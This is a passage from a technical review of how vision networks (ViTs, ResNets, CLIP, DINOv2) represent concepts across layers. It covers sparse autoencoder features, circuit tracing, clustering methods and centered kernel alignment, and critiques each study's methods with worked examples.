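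This works only if few concepts occur together. A patch that is both green and furry has the activation (6, 0). With k = 2, the autoencoder finds both concepts but returns (4.32, 0), which leaves 8% of the squared length unexplained. If all three concepts are present at strength 5, the activation is (1, 0) and "wheel" gets a score of −1, the lowest of the three.

A layer with hundreds of units has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has units. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, computed 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions with no pairwise cosine above 0.066 in absolute value. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks use this room, so that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large, nearly perpendicular set, and each direction stands for a concept people can understand. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in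 *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that directions can meet the other conditions without being understandable, because an autoencoder can find many sparse, nearly perpendicular features that mean nothing to people.

### Features from three transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* applied TopK autoencoders to the residual streams of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, all of base size. For each layer, the researchers chose an autoencoder that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. They then labelled 200 features by hand in each of 11 layers per model, 6,600 in all. They number the layers from 0 to 10, although each network has 12 blocks.

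They rated a mix of features and raw neurons without knowing which was which. They scored 640 samples per layer, giving 1 if they could interpret the sample, 0.5 for "maybe" and 0 if they could not. Since specialists might see patterns too readily, they also paid 16 students with no background in the subject to follow the same procedure. Both groups found the features significantly more interpretable than the neurons at every layer.

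Features in early and late layers were generally easier to interpret than those in the middle. The researchers attribute this to the many middle-layer features that respond to things that take effort to recognise, such as the space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

The display may also have contributed. Raters saw the most activating images and patches, the images' class names, and the classes that the feature's direction would favour if it went straight to the classifier. Patches help most in early layers, where a feature may fire on a single patch of an image, and class information helps most in late layers. Middle-layer features probably gain less from either. However, ratings of CLIP-Dissect's labels for ResNet-50 channels also dipped in the middle stages even though the display was different, so the display is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

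The hand labels show the same order as the unit labels, with colours and lines early and a growing share of objects later. They also cover features that a single word would describe poorly. One feature at layer 0 responds to L-shaped corners, but does not fire if the corner is split across several patches. The first kernels of a ResNet do not have this limitation, because they move across the image two pixels at a time. Another feature, at layer 5, responds to the foreheads of many animals, even though they look very different.

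Two further groups of features resemble ones known from other networks. The researchers found curve detectors in the second layer of the supervised ViT. On artificial images with curves at known angles, each detector responded to a particular angle, and together the detectors covered all angles. Curve detectors are well known from convolutional networks, so the two architectures learn similar features in this case.

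Position detectors respond to a place in the image whatever it shows. To find them, the researchers measured the mutual information between a feature's firing and the patch position:

I = (1/T) Σₚ [rₚ log(rₚ/r) + (1 − rₚ) log((1 − rₚ)/(1 − r))]

Here T is the number of patches, rₚ is how often the feature fires at position p, and r is how often it fires overall. A feature that always fired on one row of a 14 × 14 grid and nowhere else would score 0.26 with natural logarithms, well above the cutoff of 0.05. A feature that fired only on a single fixed patch would score 0.03, so the test misses the most position-specific features. The features that passed respond to particular rows, columns or patches in early layers and to broader areas in deeper layers.

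According to the appendix, DINOv2 and CLIP show much the same progression of categories as the supervised ViT, and both have curve and position features. The 11 categories are too coarse to rule out smaller differences. They include lines, colours, textures, objects and backgrounds, but not activities, so they could not show the many activity units that Dorszewski and colleagues found in CLIP. The progression describes only trained networks; *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) is about how features change during training.

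The closest comparison for convolutional networks is *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which built TopK autoencoders into early, middle and late layers of both convolutional networks and ViTs. *FaCT* used networks modified so that a feature's activation can be divided exactly among the image's pixels. Thirty-eight volunteers rated the features as far more interpretable than the networks' own channels, in both early and late layers. Highlighting the responsible pixels raised the ratings, especially for early features, which supports the idea that early layers look less interpretable when people see only whole images. Features also varied widely in size at every depth. For example, a late feature in a convolutional network covered only a bicycle helmet, while an early one in a ViT covered a large area of wood grain.

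### Linking features across layers

The residual replacement model, which gives the study of the three transformers its title, connects features in neighbouring layers into a graph. Each node is a feature, averaged over all tokens, and each layer has an extra node for whatever its autoencoder failed to reconstruct, called the error term. The importance of the connection from a feature u to a feature d in the next layer is

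I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the score of the class minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u. If u is 2 above its median, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 3 to the score, the importance is 3. The formula estimates how much the score would fall, by way of d, if u returned to its median.

To find the circuit behind a decision, the method picks the k most important features in the last layer. It then works backwards, keeping at each layer the k features with the greatest total importance for those already chosen. Gradients in ViTs are noisy, so the researchers also adjusted how gradients pass through some operations, including attention.

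For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit in the supervised ViT begins with features for green in layers 0 to 5. A feature for round shapes appears at layer 6 and one for round fruit at layer 8. At layer 9, a feature that combines colour and shape responds only to Granny Smiths, and it persists through the final layer.

Some links in this circuit mostly carry a feature forward, while others combine features into a new one. For every pair of neighbouring layers, the feature with the most similar direction in the next layer was also part of the circuit, as expected if the residual stream preserves features. Between layers 3 and 4, however, two features had cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 to a later feature, and their combination had a similarity of 0.62, which suggests that the later feature combines both.

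The researchers also removed features from the network. Many of ImageNet's freight cars are covered in graffiti, and the circuit for "freight car" included a graffiti feature at layer 9. For seven classes with a misleading cue like this, they removed one feature each, such as the bird feeder feature for hummingbirds. The network became better at distinguishing images of the class from images that showed only the cue. The area under the curve for this task, where guessing gives 0.5, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (from 84.9% to 84.8%). This is good evidence that the network used these features, because the test measured the network's own classifications.

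For the circuits as a whole, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a measure called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(everything) − m(nothing))

If the class score is 10 with all features, 2 with none and 8 with only the circuit's features, the circuit's faithfulness is 75%. The published figures summarise faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, for 1,500 ImageNet images.

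| Circuit made of | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Raw neurons, chosen the same way | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

The most informative result is that a limited number of features can account for more of a class score than neurons do under the same method, particularly in DINOv2 and CLIP. The 94.1% figure includes large circuits, and even random features reach 30%, so it does not mean that a small circuit reproduces 94% of the ViT's decisions.

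Faithfulness is also capped at 100% for each circuit. A circuit that leaves out the features that lower a class's score can score the class higher than the full network does, and with the cap, this distortion counts as a perfect match. A circuit can also include the error term, so some of its faithfulness can come from activations that no feature explains. Faithfulness also doesn't test whether the names people gave the features are right.

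Faithfulness concerns only the final score, so the researchers checked the links separately. They removed a circuit's features at one layer and measured how much its features in later layers weakened. The average reduction was 54% to 55% in the three models, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The earlier features therefore do influence the later ones, but much of a later feature's activation comes from outside the circuit. Because the method averages over tokens, it cannot represent relations between particular patches, such as whether two belong to the same object.

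*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) links layers in CLIP without gradients. Its network reconstructs the output of each block's MLP from sparse features of that block and all earlier ones. Each MLP's output depended mostly on features from the same layer for patch tokens, but on features from many layers for the CLS token. Reconstruction was almost perfect for the first and last layers. It was worst around layers 7 to 9, where it explained about 86% of the variance, possibly because these layers contain more than a sparse sum of features can capture.

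### Directions or regions

All of these methods assume that a concept is a direction, and that an activation further along it contains more of the concept. Fel and colleagues tested this assumption on DINOv2. They built a dictionary of 32,000 features from the output tokens of the base-size model, so the dictionary does not show at what depth each feature appears. Each token activates eight features, which together explain more than 88% of the variance.

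Linear readouts for different tasks relied on different parts of this dictionary. The 50 most important features for segmentation all followed the outlines of objects. DINOv2 therefore keeps boundary information accessible at its output, whereas Sanghavi's probes could no longer recover most of it from the last layer of a supervised ViT. For scene depth, the important features fell into three main families, which responded to perspective lines, shadows, and changes in fine detail.

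Classification often relied on what Fel and colleagues call "elsewhere" features, which fire on the patches around an object, but only if the object is in the image. When the researchers masked random parts of the image, hiding the object affected these features most. Someone who named such a feature from its most active patches would probably call it "background", and this mistake is a serious risk for any method that labels features by where they fire.

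Parts of the dictionary do not fit the linear representation hypothesis. Three features fire across the entire dataset, so they are not sparse. They encode whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Many directions overlap more than random ones would, and some are nearly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts. The overlap may come partly from the method. Fel and colleagues note that activations vary more in some directions than in others, and an autoencoder that minimises reconstruction error will place more features where they vary more.

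They also tracked patch position through all the layers without using the dictionary. A linear classifier recovered a patch's exact position almost perfectly up to layer 8 of 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply after that. Over the same depths, the directions that encode position came to span fewer dimensions, until only a plane was left, which is enough for a rough horizontal and vertical coordinate. This agrees with the broader position detectors in the deeper layers of the supervised ViT.

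Fel and colleagues propose that a concept is a region around an archetype, an extreme example such as "rabbit" among animals or "brown" among colours. A token is then a sum of a few mixtures, for example one of animals, one of colours and one of textures:

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, with zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each i

Here aᵢⱼ is archetype j in group i, and the first sum covers only the few active groups. The possible mixtures within a group fill a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Adding every point of one region to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum, so Fel and colleagues call the idea the Minkowski representation hypothesis. For example, the Minkowski sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment is a rectangle.

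Their theoretical argument starts from attention. Each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so its output lies within the convex hull of those vectors. The block then adds the outputs of all its heads. Because the network computes new value vectors for every image, the argument does not establish that different images share archetypes such as "rabbit". It also leaves out the nonlinear MLP.

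Fel and colleagues describe their three pieces of experimental evidence as preliminary:

- Straight lines between two tokens quickly leave the range of real activations, while paths that step from one similar token to the next stay close to it. Yet a sum of convex regions is itself convex and should contain the straight line. The result fits the hypothesis only if the tokens use different groups of archetypes or fill the region unevenly.
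- Mixtures of only ten archetypes per image reconstruct tokens with less error than the sparse autoencoder. The archetypes are fitted to each image, though, while the autoencoder has to use one dictionary for all images. Any method that exploits the similarity of tokens within an image would have the same advantage.
- Archetypes form groups that tend to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts. Many other kinds of structure would also produce such groups.

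If the hypothesis is right, a linear probe can detect an archetype, because a linear score is highest at a corner of a region, but it cannot single out a mixture of archetypes. Suppose the archetypes "left" and "right" lie at −1 and 1 on a line, with "centre" at 0. Any linear score is at least as high at one of the ends as it is at 0, so no linear probe can single out "centre", even though the layer represents it. A fall in probe accuracy with depth could therefore mean that a concept has moved from a corner to the interior, with no loss of information.

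Interventions would also change. Pushing an activation along a probe's direction would strengthen the concept only until the activation reached the archetype, and pushing it further would take it outside the range of real activations. Fel and colleagues suggest measuring how close an activation is to an archetype instead of how far it extends along a direction.

Finding the archetypes would be difficult, however, because the same set of activations can have several decompositions. For instance, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of three line segments but also of two triangles. Fel and colleagues conclude that researchers would need information from earlier layers, such as attention weights, to tell which decomposition the network uses.

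### How much depends on the autoencoder

Two ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights, so a feature found in one run may be only one of several possible descriptions of the layer. Fel and colleagues required every direction in the DINOv2 dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations to make the dictionary more reproducible. This constraint probably adds to the overlap between directions that they cite as evidence against the linear hypothesis.

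A larger dictionary also tends to split features. Suppose activations for terriers and spaniels point in two directions 60 degrees apart. A single "dog" feature halfway between them is 30 degrees from each and leaves sin²(30°), or 25%, of the squared length unexplained. Separate features for the two breeds explain all of it, and each dog still activates only one feature. Training therefore favours the split once the dictionary is large enough, and "dog" may disappear as a feature even though a linear probe could still recover it.

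Larger dictionaries can split an object feature into several finer ones, which complicates comparisons between layers. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, deeper layers generally needed more features, or more active features per token, to reach the same reconstruction error, except for the last two layers. The dictionaries for the supervised ViT seem to differ in size, since the example features have numbers below 1,500 up to layer 5 but above 3,000 at layer 8. Part of the growing share of object features could therefore come from splitting. The change from colours and lines to objects is probably too large for splitting to explain, especially as it also appears in labels for single units.

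Low reconstruction error does not show that features are meaningful. Chiaburu and colleagues developed an automatic test of meaningfulness for autoencoders trained on patch tokens from DINOv2, a supervised ViT and SigLIP, a model trained on images and captions. A language model is given captions of image patches and a feature's activation on each patch, and proposes a concept that the feature might represent. It then uses that concept to predict the feature's activations on patches from other images. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The usual measures of quality, including reconstruction error, sparsity and the overlap between directions, correlated neither with this score nor with one another. An autoencoder chosen for its low error, as in the study of the three transformers, could therefore still have features that people cannot interpret.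 That study's blind ratings are better evidence of interpretability than its 15% error limit.

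## Concepts found by clustering, and how they combine from layer to layer

Clustering assumes less about concepts than a sparse autoencoder does, since it only groups images or patches whose activations lie close together. Researchers use labels only afterwards, to check whether the groups match human categories.

### Density peaks in a ResNet

In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) followed 90,000 ImageNet images, 300 from each of 300 classes, through ResNet-152, which has the same four stages as ResNet-50 but many more blocks. At each layer, an image is a point in activation space, and the researchers looked for density peaks, where the points crowd together.

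1. Estimate the density around each point from the distances to its nearest neighbours.
2. Call a point a peak if it is denser than all its neighbours and is not itself a neighbour of any denser point.
3. Assign every other point to the same peak as its nearest neighbour of higher density.
4. Find the densest point on the border between two peaks, called the saddle. If the density there is not significantly lower than at a peak, merge the two.

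| Layer | Relative depth | Density peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | 0 | Two, roughly light images and dark images |
| 34 (end of stage 2) | 0.22 | One |
| 97 (within stage 3) | 0.64 | Two large ones, mostly animals and mostly human-made objects |
| 142 (end of stage 3) | 0.93 | The same two, with 97% of the images |
| 145 | 0.95 | Smaller groups appear, such as spiders, cars and some dogs |
| 148 | 0.97 | Many more, some of them single classes |
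| 152 | 1.00 | About one per class |

The first 34 layers remove the grouping by brightness, which is useless for classification. At layer 34, the points surround a few very simple images, such as dots on a plain background. One of these images was among the nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. New groups then form, general ones first and more specific ones later. Doimo and colleagues call this hierarchical nucleation, after the way ordered clusters form suddenly in a liquid.

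The adjusted Rand index measures how well the peaks match human categories, with 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. For the 300 classes, it rose from 0 at layer 142 to 0.55 near the output. For animals against human-made objects, it reached only 0.22 before the two large peaks broke up. With two groups of equal size, 0.22 means about 73% of the images are in the peak dominated by their own category, so the early division is rough.

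Traces of the hierarchy remain in the final peaks. When Doimo and colleagues joined the animal peaks in order of the density at the saddle points between them, mammals separated from other animals, and similar dog breeds were joined most closely.

Classes separate much more abruptly by this measure than by linear probes. At the end of stage 3, a linear probe on ResNet-50 already classified about half of all images correctly, while ResNet-152 still has only two large peaks. These results come from different networks, but the measures also differ. Suppose two classes are 3 units apart along one direction, and images within each class vary with a standard deviation of 1 along that direction and each of 10,000 others. A linear classifier gets 93% of the images right. But the average squared distance between two images is 20,002 within a class and 20,011 between classes, and it varies by about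 280 from pair to pair. An image's nearest neighbours would therefore come almost equally from both classes.

The transition begins at the boundary between stages 3 and 4, where the grid shrinks and the number of channels doubles, so the architecture may also sharpen it. Doimo and colleagues found the same late rise in other ResNets and in VGG networks. The rise was more gradual on simpler datasets with ten classes.

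### Linking concepts across layers

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, cluster regions of images instead of whole images. Their method analyses one class at a time, using 50 images of that class to build a graph of the concepts at each layer and the links between them.

1. **Segment the images.** At the last chosen layer, group grid positions with similar activations into regions. Go back one layer and split each region using that layer's activations, then repeat down to the earliest layer.
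2. **Find the concepts.** Cut out each region, set everything around it to zero, enlarge it to the size of an image and run it through the network. Average the resulting activations over the grid and sort them into 25 clusters by k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of 25 centres. Discard small clusters. Each one left is a concept.
3. **Test the links.** For a concept at an earlier layer, compute a concept activation vector v from its regions and a set of random images. Then test whether a small step along v would bring regions of a later concept closer to that concept's centre q.

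If h is a region's activation at the earlier layer and f is the part of the network between the two layers, the strength of the link is the share of the later concept's regions for which

−∇‖f(h) − q‖ · v > 0

The published formula lacks the minus sign that its accompanying explanation requires. Kowal and colleagues keep a link only if its strength differs significantly from 0.5 in a test with 20 sets of random images. The strength measures how consistently an earlier concept helps, not how much, so a step that brings every region only slightly closer still gives the maximum strength of 1.

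For the class "tow truck" in VGG-16, the wheel and asphalt concepts at one layer both contribute to a "wheel on the road" concept at the next. The last layer has one concept for tow trucks and another for their surroundings. Two experiments support the method. Subtracting a concept's direction from the activations reduced accuracy faster than subtracting a random direction. Image regions whose concepts had stronger paths to the class also scored higher for that class when given to the network alone.

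Kowal and colleagues built graphs covering every layer of VGG-16, MobileNetV3 (a small convolutional network) and MViT (a transformer) for ten classes. In all three networks, the number of concepts per class peaked at about 20, at a relative depth of 0.3 to 0.4, and fell to about two at the end, typically the foreground and the background.

The architectures differed more in how concepts combine. In graphs of four layers, averaged over 50 classes, the number of links per concept fell steadily with depth in convolutional networks but stayed level in transformers until the last layer. The strength of the final links to the class also varied more in transformers. Kowal and colleagues suggest that transformers are better at distinguishing important concepts from unimportant ones, and that this could explain their higher accuracy, though they did not test this explanation.

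In one comparison, the training objective made little difference to the number of concepts per class. A ResNet-50 trained on labels averaged 10.4, 8.0, 5.1 and 3.0 concepts per class after its four stages, and one trained with captions, like CLIP, averaged 11.1, 7.5, 5.7 and 2.4. Versions of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 trained without labels, or on images with altered textures, had fewer low-level concepts than the originals.

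Some of the decline with depth comes from the method. The count cannot exceed 25, and because the method splits each late region into earlier ones, early layers always have at least as many regions as late ones. In ResNet-50, the average region covers about 4% of the image at stage 1 and 48% at stage 4. Fifty images therefore yield roughly 1,200 regions at stage 1 and 100 at stage 4. Divided among 25 clusters, that is an average of 48 regions per cluster at stage 1 and 4 at stage 4. The minimum cluster size appears to depend on the number of regions, which would put it at about 32 for stage 1 and 9 for stage 4. If all clusters were equal in size, all 25 would meet the minimum at stage 1 and none would at stage 4.

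The direction of the change is still plausible. It is consistent with the unit-labelling studies, in which the number of distinct concepts grows with depth, because those studies count concepts across a whole dataset, while Kowal and colleagues count them within a class. Suppose 100 classes share the same 20 colours and textures in an early layer, and in the last layer each class has its own object and one of ten backgrounds. The count per class falls from 20 to 2, while the count for the dataset rises from 20 to 110. Doimo and colleagues also counted across all classes, and found that the number of density peaks in ResNet-152 increases towards the end of the network.

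### Clusters of patches in four vision transformers

Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, define a concept as a manifold, a possibly curved surface in activation space on which related patches lie. They compared four ViT-B/16 models: a supervised ViT, CLIP, DINO and MAE. All but CLIP were trained on the same ImageNet images, so differences among those three don't come from the choice of images.

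1. Run a quarter of ImageNet's training images through the model. For each image, average the patch tokens in blocks of 4 × 4 and pick one block, usually near the centre.
2. Reduce each vector from 768 numbers to 50 with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
3. Find dense groups of at least 50 points with HDBSCAN, which allows clusters of any shape and treats isolated points as noise. Each cluster is a concept.
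4. Give every patch vector a membership score for each concept, from 0 to 1.

To compare two layers, P and Q, they look at pairs of patches. Let d_P(i, j) be 0 if patches i and j have the same memberships at layer P, and 1 if they belong to entirely different concepts. The alignment score is

1 − average over all pairs of |d_P(i, j) − d_Q(i, j)|

For example, if one layer groups four patches as {1, 2} and {3, 4} and another as {1, 2, 3} and {4}, the two groupings match on three of the six pairs of patches, so the score is 0.5.

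Vielhaben and colleagues checked their manifolds by testing whether each layer was most similar to an adjacent one, as they assumed it should be. With the manifolds, 90% to 100% of layers passed, depending on the model. Ordinary k-means clusters did about as well on patch tokens, trailing by at most one layer per model, so the test offers little evidence that the concepts are curved. The manifolds had a clearer advantage on CLS tokens.

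In CLIP, DINO and MAE, the layers form two blocks, split between layers 6 and 7. At the split, the concepts start to match ImageNet's classes better and patch positions less well. In the supervised ViT, the main change happens abruptly between layers 9 and 10, where the match to classes also jumps. Vielhaben and colleagues liken this change to the nucleation in ResNets.

The class score is hard to interpret because, unlike Doimo and colleagues' index, it is not corrected for chance. Two patches usually come from different classes, so splitting the data into more clusters raises the score even if the clusters have nothing to do with the classes. With 1,000 equal classes, 20 random clusters would score 0.949 and 200 would score 0.994. The number of concepts grew faster at the same points where the class score rose, so part of both rises may be an artefact. The drop in the position score is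 more convincing, because extra clusters would normally raise that score too. The drop also fits Fel and colleagues' finding that exact patch position fades in the later layers of DINOv2.

Links between sparse features suggest that the supervised ViT changes more gradually. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of network that Chatzoudis and colleagues used on CLIP. They measured the strength of each link by multiplying a value calculated from the transcoder's weights by how often the two features are active together. In the supervised ViT, the strongest links mostly joined adjacent layers, and a "cat" feature was already present at layer 8. CLIP's links were densest among its deep layers, while DINO's were strongest between shallow and middle layers.

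To check that the linked features matter, Chen, Li and Peng replaced the ten most strongly linked features for a class with their average values. The supervised ViT's accuracy fell from 70% to 44%, but only to 66% when they replaced random features instead. DINO's fell from 76% to 62%, or to 73% with random features. The transcoder mainly follows the MLPs, so it could miss an abrupt change that happens through attention. It is also possible that features for easy classes such as "cat" develop early, while most patches regroup later.

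### Labels and semantic organisation

*Beyond Scalars* claims that models trained with more supervision have less semantically organised representations. Vielhaben and colleagues drew a map of the concepts at layers 6 and 11 of each model, placing similar concepts close together. They coloured each concept by a broad category, such as "canine" or "bird", from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy.

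At layer 6, the maps of all four models had some structure, but it did not follow the WordNet categories. Most concepts were shapes, textures and parts of objects. At layer 11, CLIP, DINO and MAE had clearly separate areas for canines, and DINO and MAE also placed human body parts such as necks and legs together. The supervised ViT's map was noticeably less organised. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that training on labels may push similar classes apart so that the network does not confuse them.

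This explanation is reasonable. In strict neural collapse, the class means end up equally far from one another, so the mean for wolf is no closer to the mean for dog than to the mean for teapot. But the maps are weak evidence that neural collapse happened here. UMAP reproduces the late layers of the supervised ViT less faithfully than those of the other models, and the error rises sharply from layer 8 onwards. The clusters at these layers also changed more when the researchers repeated the procedure. Vielhaben and colleagues say they trust this clustering less.

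The distance used to draw the maps creates a further problem. For two concepts, α and β, it is the average over pairs of patches of

| |α(i) − α(j)| − |β(i) − β(j)| |

where α(i) is patch i's membership in α. Suppose every patch belongs fully to one concept. If α and β together contain a share s of all patches, the distance works out to 2s(1 − s), which depends only on the size of the concepts. Two concepts with 1% of the patches each would be 0.039 apart, whether they were wolves and dogs or wolves and teapots. The maps can therefore show similarity only through partial memberships, as when a wolf patch also scores slightly for "dog". In the supervised ViT's late layers, the embedded clusters were unusually well separated, which probably leaves fewer partial memberships. Its map could look disorganised even if wolves and dogs were still neighbours in the original activations. Comparing distances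 between class averages in those activations with distances in WordNet would avoid both problems.

The colours are also approximate because they come from a majority vote among the labels of whole images. A concept for grass could count as "canine" if most of its patches came from photographs of dogs. The result also depends on the token. DINO's CLS token changed abruptly between layers 9 and 10, and its concepts at layer 11 were less organised than those of the patch tokens, although DINO trains without labels. In the conference version, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025) write more cautiously that supervision "tends to reduce semantic organization".

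Doimo and colleagues' ResNet-152 was trained on labels and still placed related animals close together at its output, so the claim does not hold in general. An earlier comparison of ViTs, *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022), also found clear categories in supervised models. It applied k-means to the original activations at every layer of six ViTs and measured purity, the share of items that belong to the most common class in their cluster.

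For whole images, the supervised ViT had the highest purity, followed by CLIP, with DINO close behind and MAE much lower. For objects cut out of COCO scenes, the supervised ViT and CLIP scored far higher than the rest. For parts of objects, DINO nearly matched the supervised ViT and beat CLIP. Purity for objects and parts usually peaked around layers 9 to 11, so the supervised ViT's late layers contain plenty of information about categories. The comparison somewhat favours the supervised ViT, because it had also trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. Purity also doesn't measure how the clusters are arranged, so it would still be 100% if every dog breed formed a perfect cluster but the clusters were scattered at random.

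*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested directly for broad categories such as "fish" or "musical instrument" by measuring how well single dimensions of the activations detect them. The score is the probability that a random image of the category ranks above a random image of something else. For musical instruments, the best dimension scored 0.80 in a supervised ViT and 0.72 in DINOv2. For birds, the scores were 0.74 and 0.70. DINOv2 was slightly ahead for primates and furniture. The supervised model had a median of 12 dimensions per category that scored above 0.70, compared with 5 in DINOv2. Training on labels had evidently not erased the broad categories, although a category that single dimensions can detect can still be badly placed relative to others.

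DINOv2 also develops such categories without labels. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found features in DINOv2 that respond to groups of ImageNet classes under the same higher-level WordNet concept.

Captions seem to bring features closer to human categories, which suggests that more supervision doesn't always mean less organisation. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) trained CLIP and DINO under matched conditions, except that only CLIP received captions. In its example pairs, images that CLIP represented as similar shared an object category or written text, while those that DINO represented as similar shared colours or a visual style. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a CLIP feature that responds to accidents in both photographs and cartoons. DINOv2 had only separate features for visual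 details such as crumpled metal. These are selected examples, and the standard CLIP and DINOv2 models also differ in their training images, but the matched comparison showed a similar difference.

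## Comparing whole layers by similarity and nearest neighbours

Methods based on probes, sparse features or clusters identify particular concepts before comparing layers. A more direct method checks whether two layers arrange the same images in the same way. It needs no labels and works for layers of different widths, even from different networks. But it reduces the comparison of whole layers to a single number, which can hide the gain or loss of any one concept.

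### Centered kernel alignment

The usual measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing network layers.

1. Run the same images through both layers and store the activations in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per image and one column per activation.
2. Subtract the mean of each column.
3. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of images i and j at the first layer, so K is a table of how similar every pair of images is there. L is the same table for the second layer.
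4. Measure how well the two tables agree:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The CKA score is 0 if the activations of the two layers are uncorrelated and 1 if their tables of inner products are the same apart from scale. If each layer had only one unit, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two units. Rotating a layer's activations leaves the score unchanged, because rotation preserves inner products, but it can change counts of labelled units.

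The plain formula gives inflated scores when a layer has many more activations than there are images. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates this with random matrices. Random vectors with very many entries are almost perpendicular and almost equally long, so both tables have large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. This makes the tables nearly identical even though the layers have nothing in common. Convolutional layers can have hundreds of thousands of activations, so studies of vision backbones need a corrected formula.

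### ViTs and ResNets in 2021

Raghu and colleagues used a corrected version to compare every pair of layers within four ViTs and two ResNets, most of them trained on 300 million images. The ResNets' layers fell into distinct stages, with little similarity between early and late ones. The ViTs' layers were far more uniform, and the early and late ones resembled each other much more.

The ResNet and the ViT did not progress at the same rate, so layers at the same relative depth may be at different stages of processing. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The remaining ViT layers were less similar to any ResNet layer, probably because they mainly update the CLS token.

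Attention distance explains part of the difference in the early layers. The lowest layers of these ViTs contain both short-range and long-range heads. Raghu and colleagues grouped heads from the first block by attention distance and compared each group's output with the early ResNet layers. Similarity fell steadily as the distance grew. This suggests that the short-range heads compute something close to what early convolutions compute, while the long-range heads add information that a ResNet cannot have at that depth.

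The uniformity of the ViTs depends heavily on their skip connections. If z is the vector that a skip connection carries forward and f(z) is what the attention step or MLP adds to it, the ratio ‖z‖/‖f(z)‖ measures the size of the copied part of the output relative to the added part. If the ratio is 3 and f(z) is perpendicular to z, the output still has a cosine similarity of 3/√10, or about 0.95, to the input. Raghu and colleagues found much higher ratios in a ViT than in a ResNet-50. When they trained ViTs without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block had very little similarity to the layers after it. Removing the connections from a middle block lowered accuracy by 4%.

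The ratios also differed between tokens. In the first half of the ViT, the CLS token stayed almost unchanged while the patch tokens changed a great deal. In the second half, the CLS token changed rapidly and the patch tokens changed little.

Results from linear probes trained on ten images per ImageNet class fit this division of labour. In a ViT-B/32 that classifies from its CLS token, probes on the average of all tokens were as accurate as probes on the CLS token until the last several layers, where accuracy levelled off for the average but kept rising for the CLS token. Probes on single patch tokens did poorly throughout. Raghu and colleagues also trained a ViT to classify from the average of its tokens, and in its last layers probes on a single token were about as accurate as probes on the average. In a ResNet-50, which also averages before classifying, probes on single positions became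 much more accurate towards the end.

How a network produces its prediction therefore affects both whether a late patch token contains the class of the whole image and how strongly the token is linked to its own place in the image. In the last block of the ViT with a CLS token, most tokens were still more similar to their own image patch than to any other. This link was much weaker in the ViT that averages its tokens and in the ResNet.

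The same experiments help show whether late ResNet stages score higher on probes only because they are wider. Raghu and colleagues gave the probes on early stages about as many inputs as those on the last stage by keeping several grid positions separate instead of averaging them all. This barely improved accuracy, so width probably explains little of the rise with depth. With so few training images, however, the probes may not have been able to make much use of the extra inputs.

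### Why similar layers can hold different concepts

The uniformity of ViTs seems to contradict the unit labels, which change from colours in the first layer to objects in the last. Both can be true, because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose the activations of layer A vary along uncorrelated directions with variances λᵢ, those of layer B vary along uncorrelated directions with variances μⱼ, and cᵢⱼ is the correlation between direction i of A and direction j of B. Then

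CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼcᵢⱼ² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Here are two cases in which "dog" has a tenth of the variance of some other property:

| Layer A (variance) | Layer B (variance) | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness (10), "dog" (1) | Brightness (10) | 0.995 |
| Brightness (10), "dog" (1) | Background (10), "dog" (1) | 0.01 |

In the first row, the layers look almost identical even though layer B has lost "dog" completely. In the second, they look unrelated, although a linear probe could recover "dog" equally well from either layer. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that, in general, a direction's effect on CKA depends on the square of the variance along it.

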